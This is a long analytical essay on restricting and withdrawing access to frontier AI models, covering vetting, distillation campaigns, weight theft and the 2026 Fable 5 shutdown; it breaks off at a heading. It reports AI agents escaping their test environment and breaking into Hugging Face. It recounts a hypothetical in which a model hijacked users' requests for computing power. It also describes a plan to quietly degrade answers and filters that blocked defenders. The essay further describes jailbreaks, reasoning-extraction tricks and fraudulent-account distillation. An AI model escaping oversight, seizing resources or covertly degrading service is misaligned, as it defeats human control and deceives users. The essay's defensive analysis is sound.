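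A provider can filter users only by attributes it has recorded. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version of the same model that it sold to the public with more safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic switched both off for every customer rather than try to sort them by nationality. Sorting them would have been hard because a billing address does not show citizenship, and a business customer's software may pass on requests from thousands of people the provider has no record of.

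A provider should decide in advance which groups it might need to remove, and record the information it would need to identify their members. Obvious candidates are each customer's country, employer, access tier, stated purpose and how they connect. Collecting more data would let the provider remove more kinds of groups, but would also expose more if someone broke into the database.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to an honest applicant who sent the wrong document. But suppose a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others. After seven attempts, which take six weeks, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A provider can prevent this by keeping a record of refusals and examining repeat applicants more closely, but it would have to hold data on people it never admitted.

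### What vetting leaves for monitoring to catch

When few applicants are malicious, even accurate vetting can reject far more legitimate applicants than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of a programme's 100,000 applicants intend harm, and its vetting stops 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The programme would turn away 90 malicious applicants and 4,995 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
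|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Ten malicious users get in, and the programme refuses 4,995 legitimate applicants. About 98% of the people it refuses are legitimate, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones. Vetting still reduces the share of malicious users, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 members.

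Stricter vetting soon turns away many more legitimate applicants for each additional attacker it stops. Suppose the provider could stop 99% of malicious applicants by rejecting 20% of legitimate ones. It would admit one attacker instead of ten, but it would refuse 19,980 legitimate applicants instead of 4,995. That is 1,665 additional refusals for each of the nine additional attackers stopped, compared with about 55 refusals per attacker stopped under the original scheme.

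The provider therefore has to find most of the remaining attackers by watching what members do. Suppose its monitoring flags 90% of malicious members each month and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It would flag nine attackers and 949 innocent members, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Automatically suspending everyone flagged would disrupt hundreds of defenders a month. If a person spent an hour reviewing each case instead, the provider would need about six full-time reviewers, which a large company can easily afford.

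If vetting and monitoring failed independently, together they would leave one of the original hundred attackers undetected after the first month, but their failures are probably linked. Someone who can build a convincing false company is likely to be good at disguising requests too, so the ten who pass the vetting will be harder to catch than the ninety who failed it. How quickly reviewers catch an attacker also matters, because one caught in the second week keeps everything the model produced in the first.

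OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and purpose checks will not prevent all misuse, and says they work alongside its other safeguards. The same arithmetic gives some reason to worry about the GPT-Rosalind biology models, where vetting is the main safeguard. The applicants there are organisations and presumably far fewer, so each is easier to review carefully, but any attacker who did get in would face fewer obstacles.

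### Resellers, borrowed accounts and front companies

An attacker who would fail the vetting can try to use the access of someone who has passed, and buying it may be the easiest way. An approved company could quietly sell its access, and the provider would see only requests from an approved account. People who want to distil a provider's model have a similar reason to use false accounts.

OpenAI forbids members from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for customers, and sends companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme. Anthropic reviews each outside service individually. It may approve a security firm whose own staff use Claude and give the client a finished report, or a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions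 to the model. This restriction is sensible because those customers would have most of a direct user's access without having been checked.

Account sharing is harder to prevent by contract, since an employee may share access carelessly or have it stolen. The individual tier of Daybreak requires a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members without one would return to ordinary access. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's passwords at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting such long-lived passwords even in its lowest tier. These measures work well against remote theft but do little to stop an employee who willingly asks the model questions on a friend's behalf.

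Using a front company is the most expensive way to gain access and the hardest to detect. Anthropic requires small testing firms to have been registered for a year, which would stop someone who set up a company last week but not a government's hackers. They can register several companies now and use them later, hire certified testers who don't know whom they work for, or buy a respectable firm. KYC checks mainly slow them down and cost them money, though the checks may also leave evidence, since a real person has to sign the forms.

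The checks work much better against people with less money and patience. A teenager or petty criminal who could otherwise have opened an account with a prepaid card must now present a convincing career in security. Such people probably make up most of those who would misuse a freely available model, and would gain the most from its help. The checks may therefore prevent a good deal of harm even though a determined state can evade them.

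### What honest users pay

Defenders bear most of the burden. They hand over identity documents, and in most cases they also let the provider keep records of their work. A security team's records may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, so a provider that collects them from thousands of companies becomes an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce this risk without ending the monitoring.

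Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI does not admit anyone under 18. It rejects some other applicants without telling them why. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that the programme had refused them even though they had passed the identity check. Support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overturn a decision. The company has also removed some members of the Blue tier because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them.

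Keeping the reasons secret makes some sense, because an attacker who knew exactly which check had failed could fix the problem. But a provider could tell applicants which kind of evidence was missing without revealing how it detects fraud. Someone who did not make the original decision could also review appeals. With 4,995 wrongful refusals in the example above, even a slow appeals process would help many more honest people than attackers.

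Checking applicants also delays access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, and high demand has recently made Red Team reviews slower. Such waits are tolerable for a planned test but far too long during an attack.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, faced such an emergency when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into its systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Investigators have to study the commands and code that an intruder used, and a filter can easily misclassify this as planning an attack. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai.

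The safeguards hindered a victim, while any attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as Hugging Face did. This shows that refusing defenders can harm them, and that some will turn to a model whose provider cannot monitor how it is used. Safeguards may still be useful, since the blocked US models may have been more capable than GLM-5.2 and an attacker would have wanted them too.

The remedy is to approve likely victims before they need help. Hospitals, power companies and firms that host other people's software could complete the checks early and test that their access works. Providers could also keep an emergency desk that grants a verified company limited access for a few days and reviews the full application afterwards. Approval alone won't solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their filters sometimes block approved users doing permitted work.

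Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should not be reserved for customers of a few closed providers, and that maintainers of free software and small security teams need them too. Z.ai competes with those providers, so it benefits from this argument, but it is right about who gets left out. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer, no certificate and no money for a subscription, yet a flaw in that program can affect millions of machines. Anthropic does let such volunteers apply for Defense Access, which is better than requiring them to have a job in security.

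### When the government chooses the users

In June 2026 the US government began to decide which customers could use some American models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting out how developers could voluntarily submit their strongest new models for government review. The order about foreign nationals that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came ten days later.

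On Friday 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a limited group of trusted users, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. The group was about 100 US companies, including their foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 for approved partners. The executive order had described a process for reviewing models, but within a month officials were deciding case by case who could use them.

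Both companies objected. Anthropic asked for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts, and said the restriction on its two models did not meet that standard. OpenAI said government control of access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. Both companies lose sales when a release is late, which is a reason to discount their complaints a little, but they were asking for a formal review process rather than no review.

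Governments can vet applicants using information that companies don't have. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a foreign military, which no passport check would reveal. Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which seems reasonable for tests of power grids and systems that move money between banks.

A short government list is a much cruder tool. A hospital in Munich may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but a list of American companies directly helps only the Ohio hospital. The list also lets officials grant or refuse access as a favour. The administration drew it up while coming out of a four-month dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of each decision was about security. Published criteria, written reasons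 and a deadline for each decision would make favouritism easier to spot and let a refused company correct a mistake.

Leaving the decision to the providers still concentrates power, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withdraw access at their own discretion. An independent body could hear appeals against both companies and governments. In urgent cases, it could hear the appeal after access is suspended. Customers who lose access to a model that protects a hospital should not have to depend on the goodwill of the organisation that cut them off.

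## Preventing copies that outlast access

Removing a user or switching off a model stops only requests to the provider's own servers. Every reversible stage therefore assumes that no usable copy of the model has left the provider's control. That assumption can fail if somebody leaks or steals the weights, or if a rival distils the model through the API. People the provider never admitted may also use the original model through someone else's access. This creates no copy, but the provider doesn't know whom to remove.

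### Two leaks from approved recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta judged each application individually. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down and said it would keep sharing the models with approved researchers, but people could now get the weights without applying.

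In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model the French company Mistral sold only as a hosted service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The files were a compressed version with a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps a developer recognise its own model. Mensch suggested only that the uploader credit the company.

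As far as anyone has reported, neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers. Meta had approved individual researchers and Mistral was dealing with business customers, but in both cases someone with access to the file did not follow the terms. A leak rate can't be estimated from these two cases, because nobody counts the transfers that stayed private, but they do support holding licensed weights to the same entry test as open weights.

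### How well companies guard their weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private still has to protect them from thieves and its own staff. The size of the files helps by slowing down copying. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the company limited outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy the model over the network, which gives the security team time to notice. An insider with a hard drive and physical access could avoid the limit, so companies also restrict who can enter the building and require two people to approve sensitive operations.

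Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five levels of security against them. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

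Companies mostly describe their protection by the attackers they expect it to stop. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic. It expected them to stop criminals and corporate spies, but excluded from that claim states that specifically target the company and some sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and cited level 5 as an example of what one company could not achieve alone.

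These ratings are the companies' own, and outsiders can rarely check them. They describe how security is designed, so they do not rule out a breach. Even if the ratings are accurate, a provider can promise to keep a withdrawn model from a criminal gang but not from a determined intelligence service.

### What distillation copies

Distillation transfers no weights, and the copying developer's gains depend on what it asked the original model. Gudibande and colleagues tested early imitations of ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters were impressed, but more careful tests showed that the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its knowledge.

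Newer models offer more to copy because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese financial journalist 许, reports that Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 to measure the effect. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. These figures don't include the model's score before training, so they can't show how much of its ability came from Claude. The gap does show that the exact reasoning is valuable, but the second score suggests that a copier can still do well without it.

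Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the volume of answers a lab collects is a crude measure of what it gains. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse, and working out how to use those answers is its own research problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected. Both claims can be true, since a skilled team may gain a lot from data that a weaker team would struggle to use.

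A copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Claude's refusals depend partly on training and partly on filters that run on Anthropic's servers, and a copier has no reason to rebuild either. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model develop dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, blocking dangerous questions does not fully prevent others from copying dangerous abilities.

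### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories bought it from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

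The September report names seven laboratories and describes much larger campaigns. The table gives the five for which Anthropic published a count.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
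| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day effort |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some of the copying needed no account. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Those customers' private data, including surveillance records and working passwords, went to Anthropic without their knowledge.

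Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the laboratories it accuses and favours restricting their supply of chips. But OpenAI and Google also disclosed extraction attempts in February, according to Just Security.

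In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The advisory has at least one timing error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the use of false accounts and the lack of permission. An independent auditor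 could check both claims if Anthropic opened its records.

The case of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, is less certain. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The US agencies later alleged that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. Anthropic describes a ten-day effort in June to collect Opus 4.8's reasoning for Z.ai's GLM models, but does not say which version used the data. These accusations make Graphistry's suggestion more plausible but do not prove it.

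Anthropic says Z.ai also tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3. The model's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. One provider's defences may therefore only lead copiers to use other models. Restricting access seems to have worked better, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

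### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, giving it to the organisations in Project Glasswing, but on 21 April 2026 Bloomberg News reported that a small group had been using it without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the group's members belonged to a private online channel for gathering information about unreleased models, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

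Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was hosted, helped by information hackers had obtained earlier from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. Bloomberg said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story appeared.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems had been affected. Anthropic did not confirm the group's account of when it got in or what it did there.

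None of these reports says that the group took the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access after discovering it. But a journalist's story seems to have alerted the company, or at least the public, while the group was still using the model. Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing organisations carefully, but a contractor's staff can use the model without going through that selection. A provider should count every vendor with a working connection as part of the release stage, and give each worker a separate login that expires.

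A second claim of unauthorised use rests on weaker evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Semafor report that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

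### Defences and what they cost honest users

Limiting how much each account can use a model is the simplest defence against distillation, but the campaigns spread their requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. A programmer running several coding agents could easily send as many. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. A limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

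Providers look for signs that one operator controls many accounts, such as shared payment details or matching bursts of activity. They can then ban the whole group, but when Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Linking accounts also requires collecting and comparing more data about all users. Students who share a university network, or start-up staff who share a payment card, may look coordinated too. Anthropic can demand identity documents from accounts it suspects. This lets honest users clear their names, but it takes time and requires them to give up some privacy.

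Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful to someone trying to copy the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and both have had to stop users from tricking their models into revealing the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's layered defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate of such tricks in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

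O'Shei, a software writer, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to supervise AI agents. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so an operator who cannot read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something. This is a serious drawback, because hiding the reasoning weakens one safety measure to strengthen another. Providers could reduce the problem by showing full reasoning to verified customers who accept closer monitoring, though one of them might leak it.

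Anthropic's other measures also burden developers. New API accounts can no longer edit the parts of a conversation that precede Claude's reasoning, so some developers have had to change their software. 许 reports that the filter for extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by filters this accurate. If a service received 100 million honest requests a day, a filter with a 0.1% rate would wrongly block 100,000 of them, and those users would pay for answers they never got.

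The US agencies recommend a more troubling measure, subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. A copier who cannot tell good data from bad may waste a training run. But if the provider wrongly flags an honest researcher, that researcher would also get worse answers and would not know to complain.

Anthropic tried hidden interventions for a related purpose in June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases, quoted its plan to make Fable 5 quietly less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later, Willison (2026) quoted its apology. Anthropic had decided instead to send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time. Visible limits give copiers something to probe, as Anthropic had feared, but they also let honest users discover and report mistakes, which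 seems worth the extra work.

A provider can also use fewer hosting partners. Each cloud company or contractor that can run the model adds staff and machines that someone could exploit, and copiers have spread their requests across several clouds to make the pattern harder to see. But many hospitals and government departments can buy software only through a cloud company they have already approved. With fewer partners, they may have to wait for the model or go without, and everyone depends more heavily on the partners that remain. These drawbacks are usually acceptable in an early restricted stage, but in a general release they would exclude many of the people the release is meant to help.

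Refusing to serve distillers also costs the provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from them. Other companies may prefer to keep such customers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still have left between 1.5 and 15 million, and the upper figure is close to the total for all three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. Such estimates also can't include extraction that the provider failed to detect.

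### How a provider would know

A stolen copy of a model's weights is easiest to discover when someone posts it publicly, and watermarks can then help the developer confirm where it came from. A thief who wants to use the weights privately has no reason to post them, so the developer must rely on its own records of who opened the files and how much data left the servers. Those records may be incomplete, especially if the thief was an administrator who could change them.

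Distillation leaves more traces because the copier has to query the model repeatedly. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Estimates of a campaign's scale can still change greatly. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the accusation in June, and by September Anthropic's count had risen to more than 151 million exchanges, partly because it covered a longer period. Once the copy is public, phrases or mistakes it shares with the original may support a suspicion, but they are weak evidence because developers also train on internet text, which contains a lot of other models' writing.

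As with misuse, finding no copy is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has stolen its weights, and its checks would detect 60% of thefts. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would detect only 20% of thefts, which may be more realistic when the thief is a skilled state agency, the chance falls only to about 4%.

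An undetected copy makes a later withdrawal misleading. The provider sees requests fall to zero and announces that the model is out of use. Honest customers lose access, but whoever holds the copy can keep using the model. A hospital that had tightened its security because of the model might then relax it, even though its own defenders can no longer use the same tool. A provider that withdraws a model should therefore say which access it has ended, how it searched for copies, and which attackers its security could not be expected to stop, so that those still at risk know to maintain their defenses.

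## Preparing and carrying out a withdrawal

A provider can find it hard to withdraw a model even when it holds the only copy. It has to notice the problem, decide how much to switch off, reach every company that runs the model on its behalf, and deal with customers whose work stops. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted the routines of cybersecurity emergency teams to this job in *Deployment corrections*. Their advice covers only models the developer still controls, because they consider restrictions on open-weight models largely unenforceable.

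### Four kinds of withdrawal

| Measure | What it stops | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a user | Requests from one person, organisation or group | The provider knows who is causing harm | The user may return under another name |
| Blocking a capability | One kind of request or feature, for some users or all | One particular ability causes the harm | Filters miss some harmful requests and block some honest ones |
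| Reverting a version | Use of the newest version, while an older one takes over | A recent update caused the problem | The older version may have the same flaw |
| Ending all access | Every new request | Nobody knows the cause, or narrower measures have failed | Every customer loses the model, including defenders |

The narrowest measure that stops the harm is usually the best, because it avoids disrupting other customers. But a provider can act narrowly only if it understands the cause. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that, at one in the morning, starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. The staff on duty suspect a break-in but can't find the source, so they shut the whole model down. They later discover that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power.

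A provider can also slow a problem down by limiting how many requests each user may send, or it can cut off everyone except a short list of essential customers. In another of the imagined incidents, a company decides against exempting essential customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and carry on from there.

### The withdrawal checklist

Most of the preparations below come from O'Brien and colleagues. The practice tests in the last column are illustrative.

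| What must exist | What the provider should settle | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person with authority | Who may order each measure at any hour, and who deputises | Ring the person on duty at 3 am and time the answer |
| Triggers | Which observations start which measure | Replay old incidents and count missed and false alarms |
| Control over resellers | Every cloud company and vendor that runs the model, and a contractual right to stop each | Ask each one to stop a test model, and time it |
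| A working switch | How to end new requests, running jobs and custom versions | Switch the model off for staff and look for requests that still succeed |
| An older model to fall back on | Enough servers for it, and evidence that it lacks the flaw | Send it a share of real traffic |
| Notice for critical users | Whom to contact first, and how | Send a practice alert and count the replies |
| Preserved records | Which logs to keep after the switch-off | Recover a sample and search it |
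| Conditions for return | Which tests the model must pass, and who judges them | Ask outsiders whether an earlier fix would have passed |

Staff on duty need the authority to shut down a model when senior managers are unavailable. In the hypothetical night-time incident, the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep, and the team leader can order the shutdown only because the written plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

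Triggers need more care because false alarms disrupt service. If an automatic alarm goes off falsely in one of every 1,000 hours, the provider would get about nine false alarms a year. Customers would probably tolerate nine hours of slower service, but nine needless shutdowns would drive many of them away. If a shutdown required two alarms in the same hour, and their false alarms were independent, a false shutdown would happen about once in 114 years. In practice, false shutdowns would be more common because both alarms would monitor the same traffic. Requiring two alarms also misses more real incidents. If each alarm independently catches 90% of incidents, both go off in only 81% of them, so a person should still be able to act on a single alarm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild measures and high ones for a shutdown.

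Anthropic has drafted a scale that could supply such thresholds for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promised to start preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The scale is useful, but its June draft set no score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model. Waiting for the most severe class before acting would also be very late, because the draft's example of that class was a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks.

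Contracts can make a withdrawal easier. A provider can use its terms of sale to reserve the right to restrict the model, exclude emergency shutdowns from its guarantees of continuous service, and set refund terms in advance. Otherwise, the provider may be under pressure to restore a dangerous model because each hour offline breaches its contracts.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models in an afternoon. On Tuesday 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies contacted officials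 that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 pm it received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

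The government's main stated reason was the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly after he refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions of Chinese access as a further reason, but the evidence for those suspicions is thin. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that issued the order, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

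Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes almost all of this. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

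The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with them, though she had received them from Anthropic. But the government has a point about how the company handled the warning. A source familiar with officials' thinking said that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have blocked all code-reading requests for a few days while it investigated, which would have annoyed programmers but kept the model running for everyone else. It would have needed the details to do this, and nobody can know whether officials would have accepted it.

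The two sides disagreed about whether Amodei had been available. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* quotes an official who said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. His whereabouts would not have mattered if a deputy had held written authority to pause the model.

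### Why everyone lost access

American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The government's later list of approved organisations was more workable, since checking organisations is much easier than checking each user's nationality, but it took two weeks to arrange.

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout, but customers still had to switch to them, and not all had prepared for this. *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the programming-tools company GitLab, reports that everyone who had chosen Fable 5 in the company's chat assistant got an error message. They could select another model by hand, and GitLab's engineers then removed Fable 5 from the product. An automatic fallback would have prevented these errors, although some customers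 would rather have a task fail visibly than let a weaker model finish it.

Security teams had more to lose from the suspension than programmers did. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and many companies with access were using it to look for flaws in their own software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the suspension left defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. On 14 June, more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

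The shutdown could not recall what the models had already produced. But Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, so it could have searched the model's three days of public use for the reported technique and warned anyone at risk. Records from the launch day would have expired around 9 July, so a provider should suspend routine deletion as soon as it withdraws a model.

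### How the models returned

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also said that Commerce Department researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

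When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, the model behaved differently than before the withdrawal. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) advised companies to retest their work before relying on the model again, and noted that they had gone 19 days without access or a return date. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer because Anthropic restored its own services first.

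Nobody had published the conditions for return in advance, so Anthropic and the government negotiated them while customers waited. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several commitments, including proactively finding and addressing security problems. The company also promised the government early access to future models. Bove (2026) adds that Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer standard than blocking a known jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors. A developer and a regulator could agree on those tests before a launch, so that both know what a fix has to achieve.

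The shutdown also changed how people outside the United States saw their reliance on American models. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5. Some customers abroad may now choose open-weight models because nobody can switch them off. If enough do, each forceful withdrawal will leave fewer customers using models that providers and governments can withdraw.

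### GPT-4o and the problem of dependence

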